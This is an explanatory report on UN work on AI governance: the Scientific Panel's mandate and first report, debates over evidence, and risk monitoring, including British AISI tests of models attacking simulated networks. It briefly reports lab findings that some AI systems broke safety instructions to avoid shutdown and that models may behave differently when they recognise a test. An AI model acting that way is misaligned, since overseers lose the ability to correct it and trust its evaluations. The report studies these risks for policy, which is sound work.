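# Monitoring AI risks and scanning for new ones at the United Nations

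## The proposal and the UN bodies it concerns

Since 2023 the United Nations (UN) has been working out its role in governing artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that work concerns what AI systems can do, what harm they cause, and what problems may be on the way. It also concerns access to benefits, which means providing AI tools, computing power, data, skills or money to countries that lack them. In April 2024 two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argued that the UN should be able to monitor the risks of AI before it sets up mechanisms to widen access. The UN had no standing scientific body on AI at that time. It now has one, which published its first report in July 2026, and a yearly meeting at which governments discuss the findings.

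### The organisations involved

The UN is made up of several bodies with different powers. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments the way a treaty does, but it can create new UN bodies, appoint their members and approve the UN's budget. The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, led by Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies handles AI. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the staff who support the new scientific panel.

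The specialised agencies belong to the UN system, but each has its own governing body and budget, and the Secretary-General cannot give them orders. Two of them do much of the UN's work on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Geneva, sets technical standards for communications networks and runs a yearly summit called AI for Good. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Both lend people to the panel's support staff. Other agencies deal with AI in their own fields, such as the World Health Organization in medicine and the International Labour Organization in employment. All this activity has produced no overall view, a gap that the UN's own advisers pointed out in 2024.

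### Seven jobs for an international system

Those advisers were the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a temporary group of experts that began work in October 2023. Two months later it published an interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). Its members declined to propose a new agency at that stage. They listed the jobs that any international system for AI would have to do, and called these institutional functions:

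1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies, through independent experts.
2. Make the rules of different countries and regions work together, under a global framework grounded in international norms.
3. Develop and harmonise standards, along with frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Facilitate the development and use of AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote collaboration on talent, computing power, datasets and open models, in aid of the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030).
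6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Secure compliance and accountability, based on agreed norms.

The question of order concerns four of these functions. Functions 4 and 5 deal with access. Function 4 covers the legal and technical conditions, such as common testing standards and liability rules, that a small company in a developing country would need in order to test and sell an AI product across borders. Function 5 covers computers, data and trained people. Functions 1 and 6 deal with knowledge, and the line between them is not very clear. Under function 1, the Advisory Body wanted expert findings "say every six months", shared risk assessments and a search for unforeseen developments. Under function 6, it wanted a global ability to watch for threats to international stability and react quickly, possibly modelled on nuclear safety reporting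 and disease surveillance.

In the interim report, the Advisory Body also divided the functions into fifteen smaller tasks and roughly estimated how long each would take to institutionalize. Scientific assessment and horizon scanning would take six to twelve months, access to benefits and capacity building twelve to twenty-four, and emergency response, part of function 6, more than thirty-six. The estimates do not set an order for starting the tasks, but if all had begun on the same day, assessment would have been running before access, and emergency response well after both.

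That timetable also lists "monitoring", at more than thirty-six months, but there the word means checking that the design and use of AI systems comply with international law. This is closer to inspection than to tracking a trend, so the late date does not mean that the Advisory Body wanted risk monitoring to come last.

### The order proposed in 2024

The civil society proposal was a response to this list, written while the Advisory Body was still preparing its final recommendations. In it Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, examined seventeen international bodies and procedures that people had suggested as models for AI, among them the particle physics laboratory CERN, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They looked at how each one affects human rights. They worked mostly from public documents and a small number of interviews,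 and they labelled the result a draft with preliminary findings. From it they drew a shorter list of four functions, in this order:

1. Horizon scanning, the building of scientific consensus, and risk monitoring.
2. International coordination of norms and technical standards, grounded in human rights.
3. International cooperation for access to knowledge, data and infrastructure.
4. Accountability, including rapid response, enforcement and access to remedy.

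Most of the changes merge neighbouring functions. Functions 2 and 3 of the interim report become the step on standards, and functions 4 and 5, which the authors regarded as two aspects of the same thing, become the step on access. The more consequential change is that they split function 6. Monitoring moves to the start of the list, next to scientific assessment, and emergency response moves to the end, next to enforcement.

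The proposal's central recommendation is that institutional capacities for risk monitoring and for harmonised standards "should be established prior to the facilitation of access". The natural shorthand, "monitoring before access", leaves out the standards. Canales and colleagues placed access later, without calling it less urgent, partly because they thought governments needed to reach more agreement on it first, and partly because they feared that spreading technology without safeguards could harm human rights.

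### Assessment, monitoring and scanning

The first step of the proposal combines three activities that need different people and different data. The literature uses the names of these activities loosely, so fixed definitions help. Canales and colleagues classed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, as risk monitoring, while the Advisory Body used it as a model for regular assessment. The Advisory Body's timetable also uses "scientific assessment" for a six-monthly review of AI policies, which involves little science.

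In a scientific assessment, experts review published research and judge what it shows, where it disagrees, and how confident readers should be in each conclusion. They do not run new experiments, so where researchers have not yet studied a question, the experts can only point out the gap.

Risk monitoring is the repeated collection of data on known risks, so that somebody notices a change in time to act. A single survey measures a problem on one date, and finding out whether the problem is growing requires repeating the same measurement in the same way. Canales and colleagues defined the term more broadly, as gathering information about risks to human rights from the use of technology, to support evidence-based decisions. Their definition would include a single investigation, which the narrower definition excludes.

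Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that nobody yet recognises as risks or opportunities. Scanners deliberately work with limited evidence, such as an odd incident, a new product or a surprising result. Most of the signs they find will not lead to anything important. Some of the earliest signs appear inside the companies that build AI systems, so the UN AI Advisory Body wanted arrangements for those companies to share information for horizon scanning.

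One example is fraud with AI-generated voices, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, or a company director, and asks for money. When the practice is just beginning, someone scanning for new risks might come across three local police reports of such calls and notice that voice-copying software has recently become free. No one can tell yet whether the calls will grow into a large problem, so the useful product is a short note advising that someone look into it. Monitoring might begin a year later, when banks and police forces agree on what counts as a case and start publishing quarterly figures. The figures may show that losses have doubled in one country and stayed flat in its neighbour, but not why.

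Meanwhile, researchers test how often listeners can tell a copied voice from a real one, interview victims, and compare banks' safeguards. Once there are enough of these studies, a group of experts can assess them. To give an invented example, they might conclude, with a stated degree of confidence, that delaying large transfers helps a lot and that public warnings help little. If the same experts had met in the week of the three police reports, they would have had no studies to assess. The banks could not have counted cases until someone had named this type of fraud.

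Real cases are less orderly than this. A harm can arrive so fast that there are figures on it before anyone has given an early warning, and people often need to collect better data after a good assessment. But the three activities fail in different ways, so a UN body that does one of them well may be no use for the others.

### A function, an institution and a capacity

An institutional function is a job that some body must do, whichever body that is, and an institution is the body itself. The Advisory Body deliberately separated the two. It described its approach as "form follows function" and left open whether a single organisation or a network should take on the seven functions. One institution can hold several functions, sometimes awkwardly. Canales and colleagues, for example, criticised the IAEA for promoting nuclear energy while also acting as its watchdog. Several institutions can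 also share one function, as national weather services do when they pool their observations.

Institutional capacity is the mandate, people, money, data and procedures that a body needs to perform a function. An institution may formally have a function but lack the capacity to perform it. For example, a monitoring office would lack capacity if no company or government sent it data, however good its staff were.

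The 2024 proposal calls for the UN to be able to monitor AI risks and harmonise standards before access begins. It does not call for a panel or an office. Most of what has happened since is the creation of a scientific body, which does not by itself settle whether the UN has met the condition.

### From the proposal to November 2026

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI finished its work in September 2024. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), has the same title as the interim report but is much more specific. It recommended an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for AI standards, a network for developing skills and institutions, a global fund for AI, a framework for data, and an AI office in the Secretariat. The package therefore included measures on access as well as knowledge. Part of the case for acting through the UN was that 118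 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside it.

On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among governments on digital cooperation and the governance of AI, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They took another eleven months to settle the details.

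The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, set up two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 experts, who synthesise existing research and report once a year. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), which meets once a year for up to two days. The Advisory Body had wanted it to meet twice a year. The Assembly's list of topics for the Global Dialogue includes safe and trustworthy AI, as well as developing countries' access to AI applications and high-performance computing, but does not rank them.

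Governments adopted the resolution by consensus, but the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts by a vote on 12 February 2026. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. The Panel first met on 3 March, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* about it, and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

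Four months later, on 1 July 2026, the Panel published a preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven domains the report covers, which include the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The Panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 July, at the opening of the first Global Dialogue. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI before.

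Most recently, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that Barbados and the UN co-hosted. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he described a framework with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support so that every country could apply them. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants at the summit also proposed shared regional pools of the processors on which AI runs, to give countries a basic level of computing power.

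Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for meeting the one-year target. The Global Dialogue is next due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

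## Scientific assessment and what counts as evidence

The 2024 civil society report made building scientific consensus part of its first step, and the UN has since created the Panel for that purpose. How well the Panel can do this depends on its mandate and on what it accepts as evidence about a technology that changes considerably between reports.

### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel's yearly report should inform policy without prescribing it. The Panel may add thematic briefs, short papers on a single question, when it thinks them necessary. It can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs can discuss the Panel's work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

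The Panel reviews and assesses existing research. Its mandate does not cover original research, testing AI models or inspecting companies, and the resolution gives it no power to demand documents or data. If a developer withholds the results of a safety test, the Panel can point out that they are missing and ask for them, as anyone else can. The United Nations says the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards. It also calls the Panel an "early-warning system", which overstates the role of a body that reviews existing research.

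Because of the non-military limit, the Panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and every other military use. The limit is hard to apply when the same technology has military and non-military uses. For biological and chemical weapons, the Panel covers misuse by non-State actors, such as terrorist groups, and treats anything in the military domain as outside its mandate. A study of whether AI helps an untrained person grow a virus might be relevant to both a government weapons programme and a terrorist group, but the Panel could draw conclusions from it only about the terrorist group.

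The phrase "evidence-based" was added during the negotiations of June 2025. Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly draft gave the Panel the task of issuing "scientific assessments", and revision 3 changed this to "evidence-based scientific assessments". Neither revision 3 nor the final resolution explains the phrase, so the Panel has to set its own standard of proof. Both drafts tied the Panel to existing research, so the addition makes little formal difference. A cautious government could read it as a warning against speculation about future risks, but the text does not require that reading.

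### How the Panel wrote its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months. Its 40 members held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report has fewer than 50 pages of text and 386 references. It rests on "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

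This was probably the only workable rule for 40 authors with three months. Requiring unanimity would have removed most statements on which experts differ, and those are often the ones governments need. But readers cannot tell whether all 40 members accept a finding or only, say, 25.

The references range from randomised trials and journal articles to preprints, company web pages and a news report. For example, the Panel describes how AI models found old flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Its sources are Anthropic, which built one of these models, and Mozilla, which used it to look for flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

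Other fields have firmer rules about such material. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that in health policy, experts score studies with a standard system called GRADE. The paper defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. A company's account of a model that outsiders cannot use does not meet that definition, because nobody else can repeat the test. But if the Panel left out all such accounts, it would have very little to say about the most capable systems. Labelling each finding with the kind of source it rests on would be a reasonable compromise.

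### The main findings

The Panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

The Panel gives several reasons to treat numbers like these with caution. A model may have memorised published answers during training. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, so a good result on a safety test is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own products and largely decide which results government experts see.

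The Panel is most confident about the benefits of AI tools built for one task and used where institutions already work well. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, and an existing care network made sure that patients got treatment. In a trial in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those with a version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the guided version reduced this harm. Scientific assessment works best with studies like this one, which has a comparison group and a clear practical lesson about design.

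The findings on risk are more mixed in quality. The Panel reports documented harm from AI-generated sexual abuse material, and from chatbots that agree with distressed users instead of helping them. It also concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but such tests alone cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

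The Panel sometimes draws conclusions too quickly when studies disagree. It cites American research in which employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers and the Panel gives no age limit for the Danish one, so the two studies may simply have measured different groups.

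### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel lists seven example areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on single tasks adds up to higher productivity across an economy
- how AI will change employment, especially for people at the start of their careers
- how far AI helps non-State actors to misuse biology and chemistry
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses, and how much pollution and waste it causes
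- what effects the whole supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
- whether the existing tools of AI governance work in practice
- how individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture, public debate and social cohesion.

Reviewing more of the literature would close few of these gaps. Companies could close much of the environmental gap by reporting their electricity and water use in a common format. The productivity gap comes largely from assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new work will appear, which can't be tested until more time has passed. Most research on individual users looks at a single point in time, and following the same people for years is slow and expensive.

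The gap in evidence on governance bears most directly on the order proposed in 2024, in which safeguards would be in place before access widens. The Panel cannot yet say which safeguards work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that they rarely include measures of their real-world effects.

### A dispute about the definition of AI

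The Panel's report defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Within about two weeks of the report's publication, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this wording leaves out the people who build the systems.

Salvaggio traces the change through earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored the word "designed", and the Panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's statement that AI learns from "experience represented by data", which he thinks makes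 a product sound like a person. He thinks the report overlooks human accountability and expects policies that rely on it to do the same.

Other parts of the report partly address Salvaggio's criticism. The Panel notes that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm in the field of information and democracy, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. His criticism is therefore stronger against the definition than against the report as a whole.

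The definition still matters, because legislators and other agencies can copy it without the 40 pages that follow. It can also steer research, because a scientist who thinks of AI as a system that acts will tend to test its behaviour, while one who thinks of it as a product that a company designed will want to see the company's decisions. The Panel has no right to see those decisions, so it depends on outsiders for the second kind of research.

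### Reports on climate, biodiversity and AI safety

Proposals for a UN panel on AI often pointed to the IPCC, and sometimes to IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity and ecosystems. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the Panel with both in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). In the two older bodies, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists control the evidence and the drafting.

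A closer parallel is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The series, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, covers risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. More than 100 experts contributed to this second edition. Specialists read the early drafts, and the full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept and made no policy recommendations.

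| Body or report | Time for one cycle | Review of drafts | Government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Several rounds by outside experts, and review by governments | Yes, of the summary for policymakers |
| IPBES | About three years | Review by governments | Yes, of the summary for policymakers |
| International AI Safety Report | About one year | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | No |
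| The Panel | One year | Wider consultation to follow the first report | No |

The bodies also differ in how they express confidence. When IPCC authors cannot agree, Bommasani explains, they use standard terms such as "likely", each of which stands for a known range of probabilities. They can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. The Panel has no such scale, so when it warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", one reader could take this to mean a chance of one in a thousand and another a chance of one in three. Bengio and colleagues used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute in their 2026 edition to give policymakers a better idea of the range.

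The arguments against copying the IPCC concern time and politics. IPCC reports take years, and an AI model may be out of date before an IPCC-style report on it has passed its first review. Climate scientists have an easier task in this respect, because the physics of the atmosphere does not change between reports. Approving IPCC reports has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

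Government approval also has advantages, because a government that has accepted a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it a month later. Oweke warns that policymakers may ignore findings from scientists who work in complete isolation from governments, and he credits the long cycles with allowing thorough review. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for influence. The Assembly left the Panel's working methods open, whereas the IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules.

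The Panel was probably right to give up the seven-year cycle and the line-by-line approval. It could still borrow the likelihood scale and the recorded dissent, which would add days rather than years to its work. Bommasani, who wrote before the Panel existed, would want it to go further. He distinguishes evidence synthesis, which collects what researchers have found, from scientific consensus, which scientists reach through repeated argument over a long period. He thought that AI policy had no real process for reaching consensus, and he wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to provide one. Three months of meetings fall far short of the process he had in mind.

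Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the safety report. The Panel also cites that report for several of its central claims. Agreement between the Panel's document and the safety report should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

### The evidence dilemma

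Governments that act on AI before the evidence is good may choose measures that do not work and make them hard to replace, but if they wait, the harm may already have happened. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The Panel adopted the term but puts more emphasis on the risk of acting too late. It says that policymakers need evidence for important decisions but may get it only after the moment to decide has passed.

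It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when a mistake would be permanent. A government can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be useless, but once a developer has released a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model.

Researchers have argued about how much proof to demand. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors held that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and wants no new rules for AI until researchers understand its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Such views reflect a real concern that a strict rule against a harm that never occurs costs money and can keep useful tools from people who need them.

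Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is lopsided. Companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when Bing Chat, its web search assistant, threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also find it easier to measure a model's openly offensive statements than its subtle biases, so the biases get less attention. And a good record is weak evidence that a new kind of failure won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the flight that destroyed it.

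Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco companies, which delayed regulation for years by insisting on more research. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". The example shows that an industry can abuse such demands, but others may ask for proof in good faith, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the camp they criticise is diverse.

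Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as food law bans certain ingredients. Process regulation governs how they do it, much as food law requires nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted requirements for both incident reports and monitoring after release.

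The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues object that the group gave regulators no particular role in them. The two sides still disagree about whether the law should force companies to produce evidence now. Process rules also cost more than their supporters suggest, because a regulator needs skilled staff to read the documents, and many governments have none.

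The 2024 proposal on the order of UN work would build a capacity to monitor risks and hold back access until that capacity exists. Building the capacity is a way of getting evidence, so by the reasoning of Casper and colleagues it needs little prior proof of harm. Holding back access is closer to a substantive restriction and needs stronger evidence because it disadvantages the countries that wait.

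### A test case: AI and biological weapons

Experts worry that AI could help people with no training make a biological weapon. The Panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. In the same sentence, it says the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood, and it cites none of the studies there. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, reporting that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

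One randomised trial bears directly on the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Chance decided who got the help, so a large difference between the groups would have been hard to explain by anything other than the help.

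A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no difference. Suppose, with invented success rates, that the trial had two equal groups and that 10% of novices succeeded without AI. If AI doubled this to 20%, a trial of that size would probably miss the effect. The rate with AI would have to reach about 28% for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. A null result like this can therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but it cannot rule out a moderate one, which would still matter for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

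The result is also limited to the people, tasks and models tested. Trained biologists might gain more or less from AI than novices do. The models were about a year old when the Panel published its report, and a null result for them cannot show that later models are harmless. It is still evidence against any claim that the models of mid-2025 had already turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

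None of the three statements strictly contradicts the others, because neither a company's inability to rule out a danger nor a trial's failure to find a significant effect settles whether the danger exists. But the Panel's wording is the most definite and comes with the least support. A sentence naming the models, users and tasks that the evidence covers would serve the Panel's readers better.

### What a year's delay means

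The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Length here means the time a human expert would need. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in the 12 months between two yearly reports. If a leading system could handle a one-hour task when the first report came out, its successor could handle a task of about three to eight hours when the second came out.

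The next gap will be a little shorter, with the second report due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. But the studies in a report are already old when it appears. If a study describes models that were a year old when the report was published, a government reading it just before the next report is relying on evidence about models that are 22 months old.

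| Age of the evidence | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 22 months | 8.8 times | 45 times |
| 36 months, one IPBES cycle | 35 times | 512 times |

The last row mainly shows why a three-year cycle would not suit AI, since no one can assume that the trend will hold that long. The measure also covers only software and research tasks, and a system that can work on a problem eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous.

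Findings also go out of date at different speeds. The Turkish result on guided hints may hold for years because it is partly about how students learn. An AI model's test score can be obsolete in months, and so can a finding that AI does not help novices in the laboratory. A yearly report suits the first kind of finding much better than the second.

The Panel uses thematic briefs to get around the delay. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief on 21 September. That brief came out as an advance unedited version less than three months after the main report. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes.

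## Risk monitoring

A thematic brief can reach governments within months, but a single brief cannot show whether a risk is growing. Monitoring a risk means measuring it repeatedly and sending the results to people who can act on them. UN agencies already do this for epidemics and food shortages, but most measurement of AI risks happens inside companies and a few national institutes.

### The monitoring cycle

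Anyone setting up a monitoring system must first choose which risks to follow, because nobody can follow them all. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, has grown to 1,600 entries, according to *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, September 2025). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that many of these entries overlap. Sensible grounds for choosing a risk include its severity and whether anyone could undo the harm.

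The choice of which risks to monitor can easily follow the news. In February 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, held a workshop with the Advisory Body to discuss the body's interim report. The workshop summary, *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance*, records a worry that the UN would deal only with current anxieties and neglect slower harms. Effects on mental health, for example, may build up across a society without causing any single event that people would report.

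Each risk then needs an indicator, a quantity that changes as the risk does. Some indicators, such as a model's success in a hacking test, rise early but may never be followed by harm. Others, such as the money lost to fraud, measure the harm itself and therefore arrive late. Jackson and colleagues recommend connecting the two by mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. Their methods depend on listing in advance most of the ways a system may fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI.

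How often to measure an indicator depends on how fast it changes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows by about 56% even between quarterly tests. Developers can also change a model at any time, so a fixed schedule may not be the best guide. Testing each important new version would catch jumps that occur between scheduled tests.

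The next step is to decide, before the data come in, what level will trigger a review. Fixing the level in advance makes it harder for officials or companies to explain away bad news. The UN's partners in food aid use a five-level scale of food insecurity, and intervention can begin once a country passes level 2. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a similar scale for loss of control over AI, which runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, a fundamental failure of the means of control.

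Finally, the result has to reach someone who can respond. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on how to protect themselves. The Panel's audiences are the Global Dialogue and the General Assembly. Neither can order a company to fix a system, so a warning from the Panel has effect only if national authorities act on it.

### An indicator in practice: simulated network attacks

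AISI has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its indicators is how often a model can take over a simulated company network without human help. The first network a model fully took over was The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

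A month later, AISI had results for a newer version of the same model and published them in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then it was already planning harder tests. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

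| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
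| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The overall direction is clear, but the smaller changes are uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six between April and May could be luck. If success in at least five of ten attempts triggered a review, a model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger one by chance about 15% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 50% would fail to trigger one about 38% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors but add time and expense. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

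A trigger at 50% would also have given no early warning on Zero Energy, because the results went from no successes to success on every attempt. Partial progress is a more useful warning sign. In the April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview. Tracking the number of steps would have given warning of a full success.

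Zero Energy is a different and harder test, so the December results do not continue the earlier series. Running some of the same models on both networks would connect the two, much as statisticians replacing a product in a price index price the old and new products together for a while. However, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for three OpenAI models, none of which appears in its April and May results. The available results show that AI has become much better at attacking networks since April, but not by how much.

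AISI's shorter hacking tasks provide a more continuous series of results. AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. To keep the results comparable, it gives every model the same limited amount of text to read and write, although this understates what the newest models can do. Between November 2025 and February 2026, its estimate of how long this task length takes to double fell from 8 months to 4.7. Even this series has little room left to measure progress. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and by May the best models succeeded at almost all the longest tasks.

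The indicator measures capability rather than danger to the public. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and the network had no human defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. To know whether attacks are increasing, a government would need a second indicator, such as the number of intrusions in which investigators find that AI agents did most of the work.

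AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, and published the results about two weeks after the release. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" on the company's cyber risk scale. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. This is a nearly complete monitoring cycle, although OpenAI, not a public authority, set the trigger. Countries without their own institute had to wait for the British announcement.

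### What counts as an AI incident

Test results show what AI might do, so monitors also count incidents to learn what it has done. They need a definition of an incident to compare one count with another. For example, Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that AI safety incidents "now impact millions of users globally", but whether that number is large or small depends on what qualifies as an incident.

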